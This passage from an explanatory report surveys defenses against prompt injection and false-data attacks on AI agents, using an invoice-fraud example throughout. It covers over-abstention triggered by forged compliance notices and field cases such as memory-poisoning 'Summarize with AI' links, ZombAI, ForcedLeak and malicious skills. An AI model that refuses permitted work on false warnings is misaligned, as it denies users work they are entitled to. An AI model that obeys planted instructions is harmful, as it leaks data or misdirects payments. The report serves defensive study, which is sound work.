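Meta-SecAlign is a version of SecAlign for agents, and SecOPD trains a model to act as it would if the injection weren't there. With either defense, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the genetic search still succeeded on 12.5% of the combinations against Meta-SecAlign and 30% against SecOPD. Both defenses also made the agents worse at ordinary work. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b to give some sources of instructions priority over others, yet fixed attacks worked on it almost half the time.

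The adaptive rates probably overstate how often these attacks would work on a typical task. The researchers picked the 40 combinations because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*. But the model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

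Many attempts don't add up as they would if each were an independent chance. With a 0.5% chance each time, 250 independent attempts would succeed

1 − 0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 71%

of the time. The genetic search managed 30% against SecOPD, even on combinations chosen for their weakness. Some of them probably resisted everything that this small attacker model could write.

### Training an agent to check its own actions

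Developers commonly use an automated tool to find injections that work, then train the agent to resist them. A study by He and colleagues found that a more successful attack tool can produce a weaker agent. Against Qwen3-4B, a tool called PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and another, RL-Hammer, on 33.39%. After reinforcement learning on each tool's attacks, the agent was tested against three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective of these succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) after training with PISmith and 11 of 40 (27.5%) after training with RL-Hammer. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think that both tools kept rewording a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished.

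PIPETTE tries to collect a wider range of tricks before training the agent:

1. An attack model writes injections. Another language model describes the trick behind each success, and the system builds a dictionary of known tricks.
2. The attack model earns an extra reward of 1 − E for each success, where E is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the known tricks explain it. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is.
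3. The agent trains on the successful attacks. Before each action it writes out two checks: whether the latest tool result tries to give it instructions, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised.
4. The system scores each token y that the agent writes by comparing its probability after two different notes:

r(y) = log [ P(y | note to ignore the injection) / P(y | note to obey it) ].

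A positive score means that the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's. Scoring each token shows the agent which words led to a mistake, but a single pass-or-fail score for the whole task can train it to give up whenever its data looks suspicious.

PIPETTE gave the lowest success rates for adaptive attacks on all three models in the table, and the agents completed about as many clean tasks as before. But on Qwen3.6-27B, the share of user tasks completed under adaptive attack fell from 97.5% to 87.5% and 90%. The samples are also small. The 5% attack success rate on that model is two successes out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

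The written checks seem to improve task completion more than they reduce attack success. On Qwen3-4B, training that rewarded only the outcome cut one fixed attack's success from 46.2% to 3.6%, and adding the checks cut it to 2.4%. But the checks raised the share of user tasks completed under that attack from 45.5% to 56.9%. They need little extra compute, with changes in token use ranging from −28% to +16% across AgentDojo's four task groups.

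If an invoice contains an instruction for a PIPETTE-trained accounts agent to email the company's supplier list to a stranger, the second check should stop it, because nothing in the clerk's request calls for that. A false account number in Halden's record is harder to stop, because the rule lets the agent use data from tool results for an authorised goal, and paying Halden is authorised. The agent would probably pay the false account. It might also follow an instruction to use the latest payment notice on file, since looking up payment details is part of the job.

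PIPETTE addresses the prompt injection half of a combined attack, mainly when the injected instruction gives the agent a new goal. He and colleagues didn't test it against false data.

### False warnings that stop legitimate work

Telling an agent to be careful creates another way to attack it, because an attacker can supply the reason for caution. The scam warning described earlier made Gemini-3.6-Flash refuse many genuine requests, even though nobody was trying to make it refuse. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested deliberate attempts to cause such refusals.

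He used simulated office tasks in which the official records showed that the agent could go ahead. He added a false notice of an urgent compliance hold to text the agent would read while working. The notice described itself as unverified and from outside the organisation, so the right response was to complete the task, checking first if necessary.

Each of 51 tasks had a clean version and a version with the notice, and each agent ran each version once. Xiao counted a task as over-abstention when an agent completed the clean version but not the version with the notice. He repeated the test with an added prompt that told the agent to put caution first.

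| Model | Over-abstention, normal prompt | Over-abstention, cautious prompt | Clean tasks completed, normal prompt | Clean tasks completed, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |

With the cautious prompt, the notice stopped Gemini from completing 44 tasks, up from 5. Gemini still completed 96% of the clean tasks, so a company that tested the prompt only on those would have seen no harm.

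The table understates the effect of the cautious prompt on GPT-5.4, because a task counts as over-abstention only if the agent completes the clean version, and the cautious prompt also made GPT-5.4 fail more clean tasks. Among the clean tasks that GPT-5.4 completed, the notice stopped about 31% under the normal prompt and 58% under the cautious one.

The cautious prompt was extreme, however. It told agents to look for any warning or hold, stop if they found one, and ask the user for confirmation. An agent that stopped was largely following the prompt, and a milder prompt might do less damage. Stopping to ask may also cause only a short delay, but an outsider who could trigger that delay on every invoice could keep the accounts department from paying its suppliers.

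In one run, DeepSeek noted that the false notice conflicted with the file's own record, which was marked "approved" and listed no restrictions, but still treated the notice as authoritative.

Agents may also react more to alarming language than to the risk itself. In a small test with seven tasks, Xiao presented the same legal hold on a document either as a loud warning or as a plain statement of facts. This time the hold was meant to be real, so the agents should have stopped in both cases. DeepSeek always stopped for the warning and never for the plain statement. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time for the warning and 48% for the plain statement, and Gemini 43% and 14%. Only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared in a second set of tasks about publishing documents. The warning also told the agent explicitly what not to do, so its alarming tone may not be the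 only cause.

### Checking a warning against the records

Xiao then replaced the cautious prompt with one that told agents to verify before stopping. If a warning came only from an unverified source, the agent had to look for support in official records or in the document itself. He also labelled the data to show how far to trust each source. The main test used 15 of the tasks, all about analysing documents, and the table shows how many of them the agents completed despite the false notice.

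| Model | Normal prompt | Cautious prompt | Verify before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

The verification rule mostly repaired damage that the cautious prompt had caused. It was a large improvement over the cautious prompt but only a small one over the normal prompt. Across the three models, agents completed 37 of 45 tasks with the normal prompt and 41 with the verification rule. In 48 runs of the publishing tasks, they completed 32 with the normal prompt, 14 with the cautious prompt and 30 with the verification rule.

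A rule that makes agents discount warnings might also make them ignore real risks. Xiao found no clear sign of this in the publishing tasks, where agents leaked confidential information in 9 of 21 runs with the normal prompt and 6 of 21 with the verification rule. The samples are too small to rule out such an effect.

The tests also covered forged evidence. With honest labels, agents failed to complete 4 of the 45 document-analysis runs. The number stayed at 4 when the attacker relabelled the false notice as coming from an authoritative system, because agents could still check the notice against the untouched approval records. When the attacker changed those records too, agents abstained in 43 of 45 runs. The agents hadn't misjudged anything, since stopping was the correct response to the altered records.

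Verification would help the accounts agent if a stranger's email falsely claimed that Halden was under investigation and the company's own records showed no hold on Halden. It would not protect the agent from a forged account number already in those records, because checking the number against them would confirm it.

### Limiting who can write the data

The difference between 4 and 43 abstentions suggests how much access to the official records helps an attacker. A company can block that access without improving the agent's judgement, as *Oracle Poisoning* did with a read-only connection.

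Software can also limit what outsiders can write. Xiao started with 63 tasks and had to drop 12 because the software discarded his false notices before any agent could read them. In one case, a retail order system had fixed fields and no room for extra text. An attacker might still find another way into such a system.

The furniture company could keep suppliers' bank details in a record that only two members of staff can edit, and build the payment tool to use only the account numbers in that record. Neither the false data in the forged letter nor an instruction to use a different account could then change where the money goes, even if it reached the agent. This safeguard wouldn't stop an instruction to pay Halden twice or leak the supplier list.

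The arrangement fails if the forger convinces the two staff members. It also takes up their time, because they have to enter every genuine change, but none of these experiments measured how much.

### Tracking provenance through a fixed plan

Many companies need agents to use information that the companies can't secure. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent handle such information while limiting what the information can affect. The paper's example closely resembles the Halden case. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The invoice contains both a malicious instruction and the attacker's account number.

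SPA handles a request in four stages:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
2. A checker works out which data each step depends on and rejects the plan if an important action depends on untrusted data.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan exactly. A second language model, which has no tools, can extract details from an invoice but can't change the plan.
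4. The system stores the results for later requests. When the planning model writes a new plan, it sees a description of each stored result but not its contents.

Every piece of data carries two labels, one for how confidential it is (c) and one for how far the system can trust it (i). If the levels form a simple scale, data that combines two sources gets the label

(max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂)).

Data derived from several sources takes the highest confidentiality level and the lowest trust level among them. A tool can run only if everything it depends on meets the tool's minimum trust level. A summary of an untrusted email therefore stays untrusted. This avoids the labelling mistake described earlier, where a memory system treats an agent's summary of a web page as the agent's own work.

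The fixed plan and the labels stop different parts of an attack. Suppose the plan is to find Halden's latest payment notice, take the account number from it and pay the invoice. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the invoice. But if the notice is forged, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still pay the attacker.

SPA's labels can catch this if the company has marked incoming notices as untrusted and set the payment tool to require trusted data. But the labels record where data came from, not whether it is correct, so they can't catch a false number in a supplier record that the company has marked as trusted. SPA therefore stops the instruction half of the attack, but it stops the data half only when the false data comes from a source the company has marked as untrusted.

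SPA with labels reduced the attack success rate to zero under one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Girrens and Wang built a version of the benchmark with several linked requests to test delayed attacks, and the rate on that version was 0.2%.

Agents completed far fewer tasks with the labels. On AgentDojo, the share fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and on the linked version it fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang explain that the checker mainly rejected plans that used outside information in important actions, which legitimate work often requires. A genuine change-of-bank notice from Halden would fail the same check as a forged one. CaMeL's strict version had a similar problem in the tests of forged data fields described earlier.

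### Auditing each action before it runs

A fixed plan is also awkward when an agent can't know its next step until it sees the result of the last one. ActGuard, a system by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, lets the agent change course and examines each action just before it happens. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built PIDP-Attack.)

Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it might need next. If its next choice is not among them, ActGuard looks for the text that caused the surprise. It removes one passage at a time from the agent's history and measures how the probabilities change. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of tool names, the score for a passage s is

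Δ(s) = log [ P(f | H) / P(f | H without s) ] − log [ P(f₀ | H) / P(f₀ | H without s) ],

where H is the history, f is the tool the agent chose and f₀ is the likeliest of the predicted tools. A positive score means that the passage favoured the unexpected tool.

If the agent chose a predicted tool, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the source of the values the agent plans to pass to that tool, such as an account number. In both cases, another language model, the verifier, checks whether the passages it receives contain an injection. ActGuard hides any passages that do, and the agent chooses its action again.

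The main tests used AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to change their plans and some outside instructions are legitimate.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ActGuard | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 2.1% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.4% | 0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

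ActGuard reduced attacks on all three models, but DeepSeek, by far the most capable on these tasks, completed fewer tasks with it. Gemini did better on clean tasks with ActGuard, which is surprising because those tasks contain no attacks to defend against. ActGuard's more detailed instructions may have helped the agent do the work. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auditing.

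CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but its agents completed no tasks with any of the three models, so its attack success rate of zero is worth very little.

False alarms can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, 87.5% of flagged passages were real injections, and the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 47.5% of user tasks under attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the figures were 69.0% and 24.0%. Attack success stayed at about 2% with either verifier, so the less precise one roughly halved the number of completed tasks with almost no gain in security.

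Wang and colleagues report that ActGuard raised the time per task from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds and the weighted token cost by about 26%. They attribute these figures to DeepSeek, but the attack and completion rates in the same table match their GPT-4o-mini results, so it is unclear which model the times are for.

On one group of AgentDyn tasks, attack success rose from 3.0% to 24.5% when the researchers removed the step that examines the values in a tool call. This step doesn't protect against a false account number, because the verifier checks whether a passage contains an unauthorised instruction, and a false fact isn't one. Its prompt uses a bill with payment details as an example of text that it should allow.

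In the Halden case, ActGuard would probably trace the account number to the forged notice, find no suspicious command there and let the payment through. It would much more easily catch an invoice that ordered the agent to send money elsewhere before doing its task. Like PIPETTE, ActGuard addresses the instruction half of the attack. The experiments didn't include a false-data attack that would test this directly.

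### Checking facts against independent sources

To catch the forged notice, an agent needs evidence about whether Halden really changed banks. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that agents should check claims with methods from automated fact-checking. An agent would first choose which claims are important enough to check, then look for outside evidence and assess how reliable the source is. It would use both to reach a verdict and explain it to the user.

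He tested the value of such evidence in 60 invented scenarios, covering areas such as finance, healthcare and charity. In each one, an agent had found a document containing false or misleading claims and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. The attack succeeded if the agent included it. The agents could not take any further action, such as making a payment.

The 19 models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all dated from 2025 or earlier. On average, they passed along 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 61.7%. Fake charities were the most successful, at 99.5%.

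Schlichtkrull then gave the agents a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. Averaged across the models, the rate fell to about 39% with the refutation, 15% with the source description, and 5% with both. The source description may have worked so well because it told the agent plainly that the source was unreliable. In the earlier experiment with real news sites, models had only a site's name to judge by and barely distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones.

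These results show what agents do with good evidence, but not whether they could find it. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations himself and knew that every document was misleading. He also didn't test genuine documents with mistaken warnings attached, and Xiao's results suggest that agents might reject many of those too.

A real checker would make mistakes. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems correctly judge only 60–65% of real claims. As a rough illustration, suppose a checker produced the right refutation for 65% of the documents and nothing for the rest. The average rate would then be

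0.65 × 39% + 0.35 × 88.6% ≈ 56%.

It could be higher, because a mistaken checker might support a false document, and an attacker can plant false evidence where a checker looks. Extra searches would also make the agent slower and more expensive, though he didn't measure by how much.

Halden's bank details are not published, so public fact-checking would be little use. The equivalent check is the phone call described earlier, to a number that the company already held. The call tests the account number itself, so it stops the false-data half of the attack even if a planted instruction led the agent to the forged notice. It does not stop an instruction that makes the agent leak a file.

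A phone call could also keep a system like SPA from blocking a legitimate payment. If Halden confirmed the change, an employee could enter the new account in the trusted supplier record, and the new account would no longer cause the checker to block the payment.

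## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly find attack text on web pages and in software. They rarely learn whether an agent followed it, whereas in an experiment they know which data is false and whether the attack worked.

### Planted instructions on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first searched for well-known injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini, Google's language model, then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

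They needed these steps because most pages containing the phrases were harmless articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study of malicious pages, opens with a directive for AI agents to treat its examples as educational, so a search for text addressed to AI could easily flag it.

Many of the real injections were jokes, requests to add context to a summary, or attempts to promote a business. Some site owners tried to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but Google considered them crude and thought most came from individuals running experiments or pranks. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

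Google reported that the number of malicious injections in an archive of web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording. The increase suggests growing interest in these attacks, but it doesn't show how many agents read the pages or followed the injected instructions.

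The search also couldn't find false-data attacks, which contain none of the phrases.

In the same week, the security vendor Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten injections on live websites. One gave agents complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, another directed them to a donation page, and a third was meant to make them delete what may have been backup files.

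Other injections look much less serious. One was a request for a poem about corn, and another was an instruction for AI systems to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". An injection requesting a secret key also referred to a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so it may have been part of a game.

Sewani considers the PayPal text ready for immediate use but identifies nobody who lost money to it. He also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools. That is possible, but people copying jokes from each other could also explain the similarity. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

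Unit 42 found a more determined attempt on a scam page advertising "military glasses", which contained 24 injections meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The page's author hid them in different ways, including as invisible text and as encoded text that a script decoded after the page loaded. In some of the hidden text, the author claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement.

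This resembles Sidot's code-review experiment, in which the attacker's request included a false claim of approval. In both cases, the instruction and the false claim came from the same source, so checking the claim against a separate approval record could expose it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-checking agent. It rates the severity of injections by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which ones succeed.

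### Planted instructions in software for agents

Attackers can also put instructions in the add-ons people install to give agents new abilities. One kind of add-on is an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Another is a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them.

Ox Security, another security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components were MCP servers, agent skills, and ordinary software packages from npm and PyPI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description or output, appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. By comparison, 16% of the flagged servers ran code during installation or loading, and none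 of the flagged skills did.

These are percentages of the flagged components, not of everything Ox examined. For example, if Ox had flagged 50 of 5,000 MCP servers, 22% would mean 11 servers, or about 0.2% of the total. The article doesn't give the number flagged, so readers can't calculate the share of all examined components from it.

A scan by Snyk, which also sells security software, is easier to interpret. It covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public collection, and human reviewers confirmed malicious instructions in 76 of them (1.9%). That is still a share of published skills, and the harm depends on how many people install the malicious ones. A single popular malicious skill could affect thousands of agents.

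A company may struggle to trace an attack back to a skill. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which summarises a paper by the vendor Noma Security, explains that a company can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what the tool returns. The company can also record that an agent loaded a skill, but it can't easily show that a particular sentence in the skill caused a later action.

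### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

The clearest field evidence of memory poisoning comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites or in emails. The method works as follows:

1. The button contains a link to an AI assistant, with a prompt already written into the web address.
2. A user clicks the button expecting a summary, and the assistant runs the prompt.
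3. The prompt requests the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts tried to save entire passages of marketing copy. Companies need little technical skill to use the buttons because free software can make them.

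These attempts fit the definition of a combined attack, at least in design. The injected instruction puts a biased claim into the assistant's memory, where it affects answers after the instruction is gone. But many of the claims are opinions, such as calling a website authoritative, which are harder to prove false than a wrong account number.

Most of the laboratory memory attacks described earlier hid the instruction in a document. Here the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, so the assistant has less reason to be suspicious. Provenance labels may not help, because a memory system such as Karunanidhi's Aegis, which assigns more trust to the user's own conversations than to web pages, could give the company's claim the higher level of trust.

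Microsoft doesn't report how often the prompts worked. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier attacks on Copilot, its own assistant. The 50 prompts are different texts, so the count doesn't measure how many people clicked a link or how many assistants saved a claim. The count could also be too low, since it would miss a button on a website if nobody emailed its link.

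In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that security researchers were behind most of the examples. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals, since companies that want more customers have apparently adopted the method sooner than criminals have.

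### Documented attacks with several stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a form of malware, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven possible stages:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the model's input.
2. The instruction overcomes the model's safety training or other restrictions.
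3. It uses the model to find out what data and tools are available.
4. It remains in a document store or memory for later use.
5. The attacker sends it new commands.
6. It spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. It achieves the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

None of the 36 attacks included all seven stages. The fourth stage, persistence, is the closest to data poisoning. The planted text either sits in emails or documents until a search retrieves it, or enters a memory that the assistant consults in every conversation. In the second case, the attacker doesn't have to guess what the user will ask.

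The paper's main table lists some kind of persistence in 17 of the 36 cases. The text that persisted was often just an instruction in an email or document, with no false data, so not all 17 were combined attacks.

The ChatGPT ZombAI demonstration of October 2024 is a clearer example of an injection that also poisoned a memory. A user had ChatGPT open a web page containing the attacker's instruction, and ChatGPT saved the attacker's text to its memory. In later conversations, this false memory made ChatGPT keep checking a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the attacker could post new commands. The attacker could then get ChatGPT to send out the user's data.

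This was a combined attack because it used both the web page and the poisoned memory. However, the memory contained commands rather than a false fact such as a changed bank account. The attack was also a demonstration, and Brodt and colleagues don't present it as a theft from real users.

In ForcedLeak, from July 2025, the attacker filled in a public form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. The form created a false record in Salesforce, a customer database, with instructions hidden among the details. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to handle the enquiry, the agent read the record, looked up confidential customer data and sent it out in the address of an image.

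Salesforce restricted which websites the agent could contact, and this restriction didn't depend on the agent's judgement. It failed because nobody had kept the list of approved domains up to date. One had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5.

Help Net Security includes ForcedLeak among patterns "seen in the wild", while Brodt and colleagues describe it as showing what attackers could do. Neither source names a company that lost data to it. ForcedLeak is a weaker example of a combined attack than ZombAI because the false enquiry and the instruction were in one record, and the enquiry mainly served to deliver the instruction.

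The table gives four other cases in which planted text remained for later use.

| Case | How the text got in | Where it stayed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, March 2024 | Email | Stored emails | Stole data and copied itself into outgoing emails |
| ChatGPT SpAIware, September 2024 | Web page | Assistant's memory | Kept sending out data in later conversations |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Document, calendar entry or email | Company documents and messages | Sent out company data |
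| ZombieAgent, January 2026 | Email or file | Assistant's memory | Stole data and spread to others |

Attacks from outside the research community have tended to be simpler. Someone hijacked an extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, by submitting a change to its code on GitHub that instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attack used no false data. In November 2024, a person posing as an administrator persuaded an agent to release $47,000 in cryptocurrency. This happened in Freysa, a public game that invited players to try to do so, and the winning message needed no poisoned record.

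Brodt and colleagues also argue that attacks are becoming more complex. They counted four or more stages in none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025–2026. That makes 22 cases with four or more stages, although the paper's abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. The increase from 58% in 2024 to 71% in 2025–2026 is small for such a small sample.

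The researchers also selected cases they considered prominent. Security researchers have a reason to publish attacks that are more elaborate than earlier ones, so the trend may partly reflect what gets attention. The cases are good evidence that multi-stage attacks can work on commercial products, and so are the demonstrations by Choi and colleagues, who used forged data fields against several coding agents. Neither set of results shows how often criminals succeed.

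### Why field counts don't give a success rate

No field success rate for combined attacks appears to have been published. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how often agents read the planted material and how often they then did what the attacker wanted. Google and Forcepoint looked for planted text, Ox and Snyk looked for suspicious software, and Microsoft counted prompts, so none of them measured either number. The company that runs an assistant could come closest, because its logs may record how often a suspicious link opened the assistant and how often the assistant then saved a memory. The company would still have to find out whether the memory changed a later answer.

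The surveys do not record whether agents that read the planted text were suspicious of it, so an injection that did no harm is not evidence that the agent suspected it.

Reported incidents can't show how common each kind of attack is, because people notice some kinds much more often than others. Suppose that 100 injected commands and 100 false-data attacks succeed in a year. If victims notice and report half of the injected commands, perhaps because files disappear, but only 2% of the false-data attacks, the public record will contain 50 injected commands and two false-data attacks, and injected commands will look 25 times as common.

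Memory poisoning makes this worse because the effect may appear weeks or months later, as IT Pro points out. By then, the user may not remember the page or button that started it. Someone who gets a biased recommendation for accounting software may buy the software and never learn that a company planted the recommendation.

The furniture company would eventually discover the forged letter, because Halden would complain about its unpaid invoice. But the company would see a payment to the wrong account and a convincing letter on file, so it might well record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud unless it had kept the agent's logs and someone checked them.
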